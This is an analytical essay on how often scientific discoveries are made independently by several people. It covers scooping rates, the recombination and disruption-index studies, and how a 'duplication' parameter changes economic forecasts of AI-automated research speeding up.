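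Interferences are more useful as evidence about causes. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, found that inventors in an interference were 1.4 to 4.0 times more likely to live in the same area than matched pairs of other inventors. Something local, such as shared contacts or employers, helped produce the same inventions. This supports the idea that shared inputs lead to multiples, but the inventors who lived near each other may not have worked independently.

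IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) describes a search for companies that filed for the same invention while the first application was still secret. Clancy uses a looser definition and gets a much higher number, counting patents that examiners later cited when rejecting someone else's application as not new. This happened to about 14 percent of a sample of 1.4 million patents. Many of the rejected applicants only had to narrow their claims, so Clancy estimates that at most 8 percent of patents had a real reinventor within ten years. That estimate still includes applicants who had seen the earlier patent and failed to design around it, but it leaves out everyone who found the invention in the patent register and stopped.

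| What the figure measures | Rate |
|---|---|
| Scientists whose current project a rival had already scooped, 1966 | 1.2% |
| Finished protein projects that lost a race between deposit and release | 2.9% |
| Finished protein projects in such a race | 5% |
| New words in evolutionary medicine that first appeared in several papers in one year | 5.6% |
| Interference decisions per successful US patent application | 0.02% |
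| US patents that someone reinvented within ten years | 8% at most |

All of these rates are far below the 37 percent that the Poisson formula gives for Merton's list. They differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because the studies allowed different amounts of time for the second discovery and required different degrees of similarity.

### How long a gap would last

Simultaneous discovery matters here mainly as a clue to something nobody can observe directly, which is how long the world would have waited if the discoverer had done something else. Clancy makes the calculation in the simplest way. Suppose a project takes a year, and the chance that someone else publishes the result during that year is p. If the first researcher drops the project and p stays the same, the chance that nobody has made the discovery after 20 years is

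(1 − p)²⁰

The chance that the gap would still be there two decades later is 67 percent if p is 2 percent, and 54 percent if p is 3 percent. If the project takes two years and p covers both years, the chance rises to between 74 and 82 percent.

The 2.9 percent in the protein data covers only the wait between deposit and release, typically a few months, so it can't be used as a yearly rate in this calculation. If that wait is four months and rivals are equally likely to publish at any time, 2.9 percent becomes about 8.5 percent a year, and the chance that a gap lasts 20 years falls to 17 percent. Another estimate starts from the 8 percent of teams that lost at any point after collecting data. Teams were at risk for a little under two years, so the rate is about 4.5 percent a year, and the chance that the gap lasts 20 years is 40 percent.

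| Yearly chance that someone else makes the discovery | Basis | Nobody has made it after 20 years | Years until rediscovery is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Clancy's low figure | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | Clancy's high figure | 54% | 23 |
| 4.5% | Protein projects, from data collection to release | 40% | 15 |
| 8.5% | Protein projects, from deposit to release | 17% | 8 |
| 10% | Clancy's illustration for an important idea | 12% | 7 |

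So in structural biology, someone else would probably have made even a fairly ordinary discovery within 20 years. But redundancy should be high in this field, because everyone can see which proteins are unsolved and most people use the same method. Hill and Stein contrast it with economics, where two papers on the minimum wage may appear within months of each other and still differ so much in data and method that neither scoops the other. The yearly chance that someone else makes the same discovery is presumably lower where the hard part is thinking of the question, but nobody has measured it.

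The formula also assumes that p is constant. Clancy points out that p could rise if a growing field makes the missing piece easier to find, or fall if researchers move on to other subjects. If p stays at 2 percent, the chance that the gap lasts 20 years is 67 percent. If p starts at 2 percent and grows by a tenth each year, the chance is 30 percent. If it shrinks by a tenth each year, the chance is 84 percent, and about four gaps in five never close.

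### Ideas that people expect to matter

The calculation also assumes that all ideas attract the same number of researchers, which they don't. This is hard to show with citations because they accumulate after publication. A paper might have many citations because its subject was important, or because two teams publishing at once drew attention to it.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) avoided this problem by predicting each protein structure's citations from facts available before the work began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th percentile. Teams also finished the structures at the 90th percentile more than two months faster, and did worse work on them by the archive's quality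 measures. In a survey experiment across several sciences, Hill and Stein randomly varied the importance of the projects they described, and researchers expected more competition for the important ones.

Other records also suggest, though less clearly, that more important work is more likely to be duplicated. Protein papers from races received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other protein papers. Hagstrom found that the most-cited scientists were also the most likely to have been beaten to a discovery. According to a study that Clancy describes, valuable patents block more later applications than ordinary ones do.

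Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10 percent chance of rediscovery each year, which would cut the chance of a 20-year gap to 12 percent. The 10 percent figure is illustrative, and the protein data support a smaller difference for most of the range. Raising an annual rate of 2.5 percent by 60 percent gives 4 percent, which leaves a 44 percent chance of a 20-year gap. The most popular group of proteins may be an exception, since it received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

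An average rate of rediscovery hides large differences between ideas. Suppose nine ideas in ten have a 1.5 percent chance of being independently rediscovered each year and the tenth has a 12 percent chance, for an average of about 2.5 percent. After 20 years, 92 percent of the popular ideas have been rediscovered, but only 26 percent of the others. Overall, 33 percent have been rediscovered, compared with 40 percent if every idea had the average rate. Applying the average to every idea therefore overstates redundancy in science as a whole and understates it for popular problems.

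*Is Science Inevitable?* analyzed more than 40 million articles and found that breakthroughs typically arrive as multiples, which it takes as support for Merton. The popularity of the problems may also explain why this finding differs so much from the low rates above, since breakthroughs should attract the most rivals. The paper also uses a broad test, counting discoveries as the same if they displace the same older reference. Two new laboratory methods could pass this test because they both replace an old one, even if they are different methods.

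Clancy concludes from this evidence that the main body of knowledge depends little on particular researchers, although the details depend on who happened to work on them. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect, because few people are looking for them. For example, Osamu Shimomura isolated green fluorescent protein in the early 1960s while studying how a jellyfish glows, a subject few others were working on. Decades later, biologists wanted a visible tag for proteins inside living cells, and several laboratories, all relying on Shimomura's discovery, tried the jellyfish protein at about the same time.

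### Science divided by war

Separating two groups of scientists for years and seeing whether they make the same discoveries would be a better test than extrapolating from a few months. Governments have twice separated scientists this way on a large scale, though not to study discovery.

The First World War split science between the Allies and the Central Powers. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. They translated paper titles into English and measured how closely each one resembled the five most similar titles from its own side and from the enemy's. Before 1914, American papers were about as similar to German ones as to other American ones. The gap between the two sides grew every year of the war. It stopped growing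 when journals began to circulate again, but it did not fully close.

If discoveries followed mainly from the state of knowledge in 1914, both sides should have kept working on much the same things. They diverged within four years, which counts against a strong form of inevitability. But similar titles measure only topics, and two groups can study different topics for a few years and still arrive at each other's results later. A war also gives each government its own reasons to redirect research.

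The Cold War lasted much longer. Clancy also describes work by Borjas and Doran on the collapse of the Soviet Union, which found that Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different subfields. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability theory starting in the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold opened up a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than their numbers would suggest. After 1990 they cited Soviet papers much more often. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, then found that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on it.

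Diaconis's story fits a low rate of rediscovery, but it is memorable partly because it is extreme. There are also counterexamples, such as the theorem in computational complexity that Cook and Levin reached on opposite sides of the Iron Curtain. The separation was also incomplete. After it ended, neither the number of papers by American mathematicians nor the citations to them changed much, which is hard to explain if the Soviets had decades of essential results that the Americans lacked. Clancy suggests testing this directly by taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and counting how many had an American counterpart. This would separate the important results from the rest, which neither study does.

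### Three proposed counterfactual discoveries

Individual cases can't show how often independent discovery happens, but they can show what a long wait for a second discoverer would involve. People looking for counterfactual discoveries often propose general relativity, Claude Shannon's information theory and Mendel's laws.

Einstein thought special relativity had been ripe for discovery in 1905, since Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of it. General relativity is a stronger candidate for a discovery that depended on one person, because Hilbert, the nearest rival, was building on Einstein's work. Yet everyone in the field could see the problem it solved, how to fit gravity into special relativity, and Max Abraham, Gunnar Nordström and Gustav Mie all proposed their own theories between 1912 and 1913. If the discovery is described broadly, as a relativistic theory of gravity,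 it was a multiple.

Einstein explained gravity as the curvature of space and time. Nordström's theory was simpler and consistent, and without Einstein physicists might have accepted it for a while. But it got the orbit of Mercury wrong, and astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit didn't match Newton's theory, so someone would have had a reason to keep looking. The history makes a long delay in finding Einstein's theory plausible, but it doesn't show whether the delay would have been five years or fifty.

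Others likewise arrived at parts of Shannon's theory. His 1948 paper gave a formula for the most information that a noisy channel can carry. In the same year Norbert Wiener published a closely related measure of information, and engineers including William Tuller in the United States and Jacques Laplume in France arrived at similar formulas for the channel. They lacked Shannon's theorem that suitable codes can bring errors as close to zero as one likes at any transmission rate below that limit. Shannon's admirers add that founding a field usually takes several people many years, and that he did most of it in one paper. If they are right, the field would have taken longer to develop without him, even though no single piece of the theory was out of others' reach.

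Mendel's work is the cleanest test, because hardly anyone noticed his paper. He published his experiments on peas in 1866, and in 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns each announced the same ratios. Erich von Tschermak soon followed. Both de Vries and Correns had read Mendel before publishing, so historians still argue about how much each had worked out alone. The historian Robert Olby has argued that Mendel was mainly interested in hybrids and the origin of species, and that biologists in 1900 read their own questions about heredity into his paper. On that view, Mendel didn't fully see why his paper would matter.

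With a 2 percent yearly chance, rediscovery becomes as likely as not after 34 years, which is how long it took for Mendel's laws. But at a steady 2 percent, the chance of two or more independent rediscoveries in any one year, as happened in 1900, is about 1 in 5,000. The yearly chance must have been very low for decades and then jumped. In the meantime, biologists had watched chromosomes divide, and several had begun crossing plants to find out how distinct traits are inherited.

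## 1986 to 2025: tests of whether breakthroughs recombine old ideas

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much. He compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood, for instance by making it less viscous, with 34 on why such changes might help Raynaud's patients, and ran no experiments. The two groups of researchers didn't cite each other, so nobody could have found the connection by following references.

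Doctors at Albany Medical College soon tested the idea. Their double-blind trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), compared fish oil with olive oil in 32 patients. Swanson quotes their conclusion that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold. The trial was small, but the hypothesis was clearly worth testing. If the Albany doctors thought of it without having read Swanson, the two discoveries were a multiple, about two years apart.

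The findings Swanson combined had all been published, but he knew of nobody who had put them together before. Probably very few people read both literatures. Suppose each of a million scientists has a 1 in 1,000 chance of knowing the fish oil research and, independently, the same chance of knowing the Raynaud's research. About 1,000 people then know each subject, but on average only one knows both. If the two ideas had come from the same field, all 1,000 might have known both. So even when everything needed for a recombination is published, there may be hardly anyone who knows enough to make it.

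### Too many pairs to test

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, turned recombination into a theory of economic growth. The model treats research like plant breeding, in which breeders cross existing varieties and keep the offspring that do well. A stock of n ideas contains

n(n − 1)/2

possible pairs, and each pair that works joins the stock and can be crossed again. With 100 ideas there are 4,950 pairs. With 1,000 ideas there are 499,500, about a hundred times as many.

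Testing can't keep up with this. Suppose a field has as many researchers as ideas, and each researcher can test ten pairs a year.

| Ideas and researchers | Possible pairs | Tests per year | Years to test every pair once | Share of tested pairs with two or more testers in a year, if researchers choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 4,950 | 1,000 | 5 | 10% |
| 1,000 of each | 499,500 | 10,000 | 50 | 1% |

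Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to turn the many possible ideas into usable ones, rather than our ability to come up with them. Every discovery in this imaginary field is a recombination, but the last column shows that multiples become ten times rarer as the field grows, because researchers spread out over far more pairs of ideas.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones asks why combinations matter so little in a model like Weitzman's, where their number soon stops being a constraint. Part of the answer is that the best combination improves much more slowly than the number of combinations grows. If quality follows an exponential distribution, the best of N random recipes is roughly ln N times as good as the average one. A hundred ingredients that can each be included or left out make 2¹⁰⁰ recipes, and the best is about 70 times as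 good as the average. Two hundred ingredients square the number of recipes but only double the quality of the best one. Someone also has to find that recipe, which is the same problem Weitzman described.

### Patents and unusual references

Almost any invention looks like a combination if one describes its parts in enough detail, so testing the theory requires a fixed list of parts. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) used as its list the codes the US Patent Office uses to classify the technologies that make an invention new. There are about 161,000 codes. Whenever the office adds one, examiners reclassify older patents too, which makes the codes comparable over two centuries.

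Of all US patents from 1790 to 2010, 77 percent have at least two classification codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12 percent now. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, but inventors kept combining existing ones in new ways at a steady rate. About 60 percent of patents have a combination of codes that no earlier patent had.

Inventors are in no danger of running out of new combinations. The codes can form about 13 billion pairs, and the United States had granted only around eight million patents by 2010. Most of the untried pairs are presumably useless, such as Youn and colleagues' example of an espresso-making toothbrush.

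These numbers fit recombination well, but the method is biased towards that result. An examiner who can describe a new device with existing codes will record it as a combination, regardless of how the inventor came up with it. The count also gives a trivial improvement the same weight as the transistor, so it can't show where breakthroughs come from.

For scientific papers, Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced a measure in 2013 that uses the journals in a paper's reference list. For each pair of journals, they compared how often papers cite both with how often this would happen if someone shuffled the references at random:

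z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

If shuffling gives an average of 100 papers that cite both journals, with a standard deviation of 10, and only 60 papers actually cite both, then z is −4 and the pair is unusual. Two sociology journals would get a high z, and a sociology journal paired with a physics journal would get a low one. A paper's atypicality is the 10th percentile of its z-scores with the sign reversed, so a high value means that the paper cites at least some unusual pairs of journals.

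*Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reviews this work and what followed. Uzzi's team studied 17.9 million papers published from 1955 to 2005 and found that papers with unusual combinations tended to receive more citations. Papers with a mostly conventional reference list and a few unusual pairs did best, and were about twice as likely as others to be highly cited.

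Citations partly measure how useful a paper is to other people, and studies that use other measures give less support to the idea that breakthroughs combine distant ideas. In 230,000 physics papers, Fontana and colleagues found that unusual references were associated with interdisciplinary work but not strongly linked to Nobel Prizes. Kaplan and Vakili used the text of 2,384 nanotechnology patents to identify those that started new topics, and found that their inventors had searched near their own field more often than far from it.

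### Displacing the dominant idea

In *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), the latest version of their study, Li, Lin and Wu argue that a breakthrough typically replaces the dominant idea on the same problem, which they think the theory of recombination misses. The new idea has to do the same job as the old one, but better. Joining ideas from distant fields rarely produces such a substitute. For example, a combined microwave and television would be novel, but it wouldn't replace either appliance.

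To measure displacement they use the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith introduced for patents in 2017. It sorts later papers into three groups:

D = (Nₐ − N_b) / (Nₐ + N_b + N_c)

Nₐ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_b is the number that cite both, and N_c is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 120 cite only the references, then D is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 120), or 0.2. D ranges from −1, when all the later papers counted cite both the paper and its references, to 1, when they all cite only the paper.

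Li and colleagues found that atypicality and disruption are negatively correlated across about 41 million articles published since 1965. The correlation was negative in every broad field, period and team size they examined. They also looked at 2,461 works that exist in two versions, such as a conference paper and a later journal article, on average two and a half years apart. Disruption tended to fall when the references became more unusual from one version to the other. The share of all papers with a positive disruption score (D) fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, while the share with positive atypicality rose from about 20 percent to more than 50 percent.

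One example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which founded the theory of computation. Its seven references were all to mainstream mathematics and logic, so it scores as very conventional (an atypicality of −13.75). Yet it has an extremely high disruption score (D) of 0.71. More generally, among highly cited papers with a positive D, the more disruptive ones are closer in topic to their own most-cited reference. From the least to the most disruptive papers in that group, topic similarity rises by 65 percentile points, or by 29 after controlling for field, date and citations.

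*AI speeds up science, but scientists should guide its direction* (2024), by the same researchers, adds that AI may speed up the wrong kind of science because it recombines old ideas.

All this is evidence about how far apart the combined ideas were, not about whether old ideas were combined at all. The earlier version of the study concedes that all creative thinking involves some recombination. A discovery can come from recombining old ideas and then displace an older one. Darwin and Wallace combined Malthus's ideas with natural history, and their theory displaced the older account of species. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is one of the ten breakthroughs that Li and colleagues discuss because it displaced an older design called LSTM. But other researchers had already been adding its central component, attention, to LSTM networks.

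If the displacement view is right that breakthroughs tend to combine ideas from a single field, simultaneous discovery of breakthroughs is more likely, because everyone in the field has those ideas. On this account, Swanson's hypothesis is unusual because the ideas it combined were so far apart, and many more people should be in a position to make a typical breakthrough.

### Problems with the index

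The negative correlation may partly come from the length of reference lists. When a paper has more references, more later papers will cite at least one of them, which increases N_b and N_c and usually pushes a positive D towards zero. Revised versions often have longer lists, and one example went from 11 references to 47. As a check, Li and colleagues tried a second measure of novelty, the largest distance between any two fields in the reference list. Adding references can increase that distance but never reduce it, so a longer list can raise this kind of novelty and lower disruption even if the idea in the paper hasn't changed. Splitting the papers by field, period, team size or citations doesn't remove the problem.

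*Is Science Inevitable?* answers that the length of a paper's reference list makes no difference when two other quantities are held fixed: how often later authors cite the paper alone rather than with its references, and how its citation count compares with that of its most-cited reference. But a longer list would change the first quantity, so holding it fixed hides the effect of length.

*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) shows that the second quantity, the disruption index, mostly compares a paper with the most famous work it cites, even if the two are not rivals. A 2019 paper on bird migration scores 0.00005 because its most-cited reference is a very popular statistical method, which a study of geese could not replace. Borrowing a famous tool from another field is therefore enough to make a paper look both atypical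 and undisruptive.

A few citations can also produce a high disruption score. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper gets D = 0.33 if the calculation includes only three later papers, two of which cite the paper but not its references and one of which cites both. By Li and colleagues' cut-off of 0.3, that would put it among the most disruptive 1 percent of all papers. They also reanalysed the data behind a 2026 study of ageing scientists. Iraq and Nigeria came out as the most disruptive countries, with more than 55 percent of their papers scoring above zero, compared with 27 percent for China. Larrègue and Gingras suspect that the index reflects local citation habits.

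This objection weakens the correlation less, because Li and colleagues also found it among papers with more than 100 citations. Their case studies are weaker evidence, because they chose the ten breakthroughs by asking scientists to name disruptive papers, which makes high disruption scores likely. Including a list from the journal *Nature*, the study gives atypicality scores for 17 different breakthroughs, and eight of them are positive. Only about 20 percent of all papers scored above zero in 1965, so these scores hardly show that breakthroughs tend to be conventional papers.

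Individual papers' scores are also unstable. The transformer paper has a D of 0.03 in *Is Science Inevitable?* and 0.46 in *Innovation by Displacement*, which appeared ten months later. The score for Turing's paper rises from 0.22 to 0.71. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, tested D on 302 Nobel Prize-winning papers. Once they accounted for citations and their own alternative measure, D had no significant relation to winning.

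The evidence suggests that distant recombination is not the usual source of breakthroughs, and Fontana's and Kaplan and Vakili's results support this conclusion without using this index. The evidence for a trade-off between novelty and displacement is much weaker.

### Is it the same discovery?

*Is Science Inevitable?* relies on this index to search for multiples among 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. It groups papers that share a most-cited reference, on the reasoning that they must be solving the same problem.

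The evidence for this is that 62 percent of highly disruptive papers share a field with their most-cited reference, compared with roughly 1.5 percent if fields were random. But scientists mostly cite their own field, so random fields are too easy a comparison. The classification has only 292 fields, one of which is all of molecular biology, so two papers in the same field can be about entirely different things. The other 38 percent aren't even in the same field as the work they supposedly displaced.

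The long tail that counts against a Poisson model of Merton's list also appears in these citation data, in Simonton's later list of 1,434 multiples and in the protein data. Its presence in four different collections makes it hard to attribute to the index, but doesn't establish that most breakthroughs are multiples. The study counts 624 multiples from citation data. If these all come from the 12,564 papers, they would have to average about ten papers each for half of the breakthroughs to belong to a multiple.

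Its two main examples show what can go wrong. Alonzo Church and Turing both proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide every question of logic. Turing reached the result before he learned of Church's work, so this is a real multiple. But the reference they supposedly displaced is Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. That proof still holds, and it answers a different question.

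The other example is the structure of DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick, and separately Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, rejected Linus Pauling's triple helix in 1953. These two pairs did work on the same problem, but not independently. Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's research, and Crick had read a report with some of her measurements.

Kim and colleagues show that the index can also miss real multiples. If two teams make the same discovery and 100 later papers cite both teams but nothing older, each team's paper has a D of 1. If one team adds a courtesy citation to the other, its paper's D falls to −1, because all 100 later papers now cite both that paper and one of its references. Something close to this happened in November 1974, when teams under Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, the J/psi. Their papers appeared in the same issue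 of a journal and cited each other. One of them has a D of −0.64, so a search restricted to disruptive papers would miss it. Without the mutual citations, its D would have been 0.80.

Kim and colleagues propose a different method, in which a program takes random walks through the citation network and learns two positions for each paper, one from the work it drew on and one from the work that later drew on it. Papers that other scientists use in the same way end up with nearly the same second position. Among physics papers from the same year, this produced 18,417 candidate pairs. The researchers checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations and accepted 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers. Only 34 of the 80 had an independent rival, so even this better method needs someone to read the papers and rule out false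 matches.

### Why frequency doesn't measure recombination

Treating multiples as evidence of recombination assumes that recombinations tend to have several discoverers and that other discoveries tend to have one. But both kinds include cases with one discoverer and cases with several.

| | Multiple | Singleton |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly recombination** | A magnetic-field model built from cold atoms, 2013 | Fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome, 1986 |
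| **Mainly something else** | The J/psi particle, 1974 | Green fluorescent protein, early 1960s |

In the first case, two teams trapped very cold atoms in a grid of laser light and made them behave like electrons in a strong magnetic field. The model of such electrons was decades old and both teams had the laser techniques, so someone was likely to combine them. In its paper, which Kim and colleagues quote, one team mentions that it had recently heard of the other's work. Swanson's hypothesis was just as much a recombination, but hardly anyone knew both halves.

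Discovering the J/psi particle required an accelerator. Theorists had already suggested a fourth kind of quark, which the particle turned out to contain, but nobody could have established the particle's existence and mass by combining papers. Two teams found it because both were running suitable experiments. Osamu Shimomura's discovery of a jellyfish protein also required laboratory work, but very few people had any reason to look for that protein.

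These labels are debatable, since every experiment combines existing instruments and someone may still find a forgotten rival to Swanson. But even if the labels were perfect, the rate of multiples would depend on how many people were searching and how much they agreed about where to look. The earlier example of a field with 1,000 ideas shows how strong this effect is, if we assume that the same share of pairs works everywhere and that whoever tests a working pair makes the discovery.

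| Who searches, and where | Share of discoveries that are multiples after a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers, among all pairs | 1% |
| 10,000 researchers, among all pairs | 10% |
| 1,000 researchers, among the 1 percent of pairs that everyone considers promising | 69% |

Every discovery in all three rows is a recombination, but the rate of multiples is very low in the first field and high in the third, so it is a poor measure of how common recombination is.

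Teams racing to determine protein structures use much the same method on nearly every protein, but the structures expected to earn the most citations drew the most competing teams.

A better test would count, for a given recombination, the researchers who had cited both source literatures before anyone combined them, and then check how many of those researchers made the discovery. The first count would be large for the cold-atom experiments but may have been zero for fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

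## 1995 to 2026: duplicate effort in forecasts of AI-accelerated research

Since 1995, economists have used a parameter to represent the loss from duplicated research, and forecasters now use it to estimate how fast AI would improve if AI systems did the research.

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to repair a popular theory. Many models at the time predicted that more research would mean faster economic growth, and the record of the industrialised countries didn't bear this out. In Jones's version, knowledge grows according to

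dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

where A is the stock of knowledge, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The duplication exponent, λ, is the percentage rise in research output when the number of researchers working in parallel rises by 1 percent. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.7, they make 2^0.7, or about 1.6 times as much, and ten times as many make five times as much. Economists call the shortfall the "stepping on toes" effect.

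The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new work. A positive φ means earlier discoveries help with later ones, and a negative φ means the easy discoveries have already been made. A fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate only if φ is exactly 1. If φ is lower, a field needs more and more researchers to maintain its growth rate.

Counts of multiples are evidence about λ but not about φ, because λ concerns people working at the same time. But λ also covers losses that these counts don't include, such as near-duplicates, failed attempts at the same problem, and the time people spend telling each other what they are doing.

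### Why past growth doesn't reveal λ

Forecasters usually replace φ with β = 1 − φ. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is then δL^λ/A^β, which stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate.

Suppose the number of researchers in a field doubles every 24 months, while the quality of its algorithms doubles every 18 months. The ratio λ/β, which forecasters call r, must then be 24/18, or 1.33. A λ of 1.2 with a β of 0.9, which implies no duplication, fits this history exactly, but so does a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.45, which implies a great deal. We can infer only this ratio from steady growth, not the amount of duplication.

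The ratio r matters because of a possible feedback loop. If AI does all the research, better AI software amounts to more researchers, so L rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. How quickly it speeds up or slows down depends on λ − β, and therefore on λ itself.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff sets λ, the "parallelization penalty", to 0.7. Forethought uses 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and says in a footnote that it isn't aware of good evidence about the value. The paper's range for a related parameter implies that λ could be from 0.3 to 1.2.

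An even higher figure appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose many co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper averages estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three areas of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Taken literally, this λ means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, so they help each other far more than they get in each other's way.

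I would not put much weight on the 1.40. The estimates measure research effort by the number of people publishing in an area, which misses useful work in neighbouring areas. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, including one that runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

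### How much the forecasts depend on λ

Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months after full automation. They start with software quality doubling in 4.5 months. With λ − β at 0.39, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

Repeating their calculation with lower values of λ gives two very different answers, depending on what happens to β.

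| λ | If β stays at 1.01 | If r stays at 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | Tenfold pace after 17 months | Tenfold pace after 17 months |
| 1.0 | Pace stays almost constant | Tenfold pace after 23 months |
| 0.6 | Each doubling takes 33% longer than the last | Tenfold pace after 37 months |
| 0.3 | Each doubling takes 64% longer than the last | Tenfold pace after 6 years |

The middle column, where duplication appears to prevent the forecast acceleration, changes λ alone, so its values no longer fit the past. A λ of 0.6 with a β of 1.01 implies that software improved only about 0.6 times as fast as the number of researchers grew, but by the historical estimates it improved faster than that number grew. The right-hand column keeps the historical ratio of λ to β. If the estimate of r is sound, heavy duplication delays the acceleration by a couple of years but doesn't prevent it.

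Forethought's model treats faster thinking and additional researchers separately. In the simple version of the model, if 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each human researcher, the extra speed would make software progress 5.5 times faster. The extra copies would make it only 2.8 times faster because they would partly duplicate each other's work. Together, the two changes would make progress 15 times faster. Without any duplication, it would be 30 times faster, and with more duplication (λ = 0.3), about 9 times.

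The published forecast is less sensitive than this, because Forethought also used interviews and other methods to arrive at its median speed-up of 8. Forethought puts the chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year at 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years at 20 percent. After the initial jump, λ affects only how quickly the pace changes. If r stays at 2.5, software has to double five or six times before the pace of progress doubles. That number rises to 11 if λ is 0.3 and falls to about 3 if λ is 1.2.

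Davidson's earlier model reaches full automation in 2040 on its best-guess settings with the penalty at 0.7, but in 2027 on its aggressive settings. On LessWrong, Kannegieter apparently estimated that a harsher penalty shifts the date by about five years on the best-guess settings and by less on the aggressive ones. That is a big change, but the model's other assumptions matter more.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares estimates of how much faster a company's employees would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood's own guess is about 5 times. It reads the model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, as implying about 8 times. An estimate by Anthropic, which makes the Mythos model, implies something like 40 times.

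Adding workers creates duplicate effort in a way that making the same workers faster does not. With λ at 0.6, a company would need about 15 times as many workers to get the same gain without any increase in speed on Redwood's guess, and 32 times as many on Redwood's reading of the AI Futures Project's model. Forecasts that treat a million AI researchers as one quantity of labour therefore leave out how much of that labour comes from speed.

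### An illustration: from multiples to λ

All the calculations so far keep λ constant however large the workforce becomes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that λ can't be constant. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. Yet if λ were constant, enough engineers could double it in any length of time, however short.

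A larger version of the earlier example with ten open problems shows how λ might fall, and how it relates to multiples. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that a field has K results within reach this year, all equally easy to find, and that each of L researchers finds one of them at random. If x = L/K, the Poisson formula says that a share e^(−x) of the results stays unfound. The number of distinct results is therefore

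K(1 − e^(−x))

One more researcher adds a new result only if nobody else has found it, which has probability e^(−x). The researchers already there have added (1 − e^(−x))/x new results each, on average. Dividing the first number by the second gives the local value of λ:

λ = x e^(−x) / (1 − e^(−x))

The numerator of this fraction is also the probability that a result has exactly one discoverer, and the denominator is the probability that it has at least one. So in this model λ equals the share of discoveries that are singletons.

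Some surveys of human science put the share of multiples at around 3 percent. That would make λ 0.97 and x about 0.06, or one researcher for every 16 or 17 results within reach. Duplication would then cost almost nothing today. But λ falls as the field fills up:

| Assumption | Results with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ constant at 0.97 | 9.3 times as many | 87 times | 813 times |
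| λ constant at 0.6 | 4.0 times | 16 times | 63 times |
| Fixed pool, 3% multiples today | 7.7 times | 17 times | 17 times |
| Fixed pool, 10% multiples today | 4.7 times | 5.3 times | 5.3 times |

If 3 percent of discoveries are multiples, ten times as many researchers still find much more, although λ falls to 0.73. A hundred times as many find nearly everything, and adding more beyond that adds almost nothing. The number of discoveries can't rise more than 17-fold because the original researchers were already finding one seventeenth of what was there.

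The right-hand columns are the relevant ones for AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as current systems. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the low end could be a thousandfold increase. A low rate of multiples among humans is good evidence that the next few researchers will be useful, but very weak evidence that the millionth will be.

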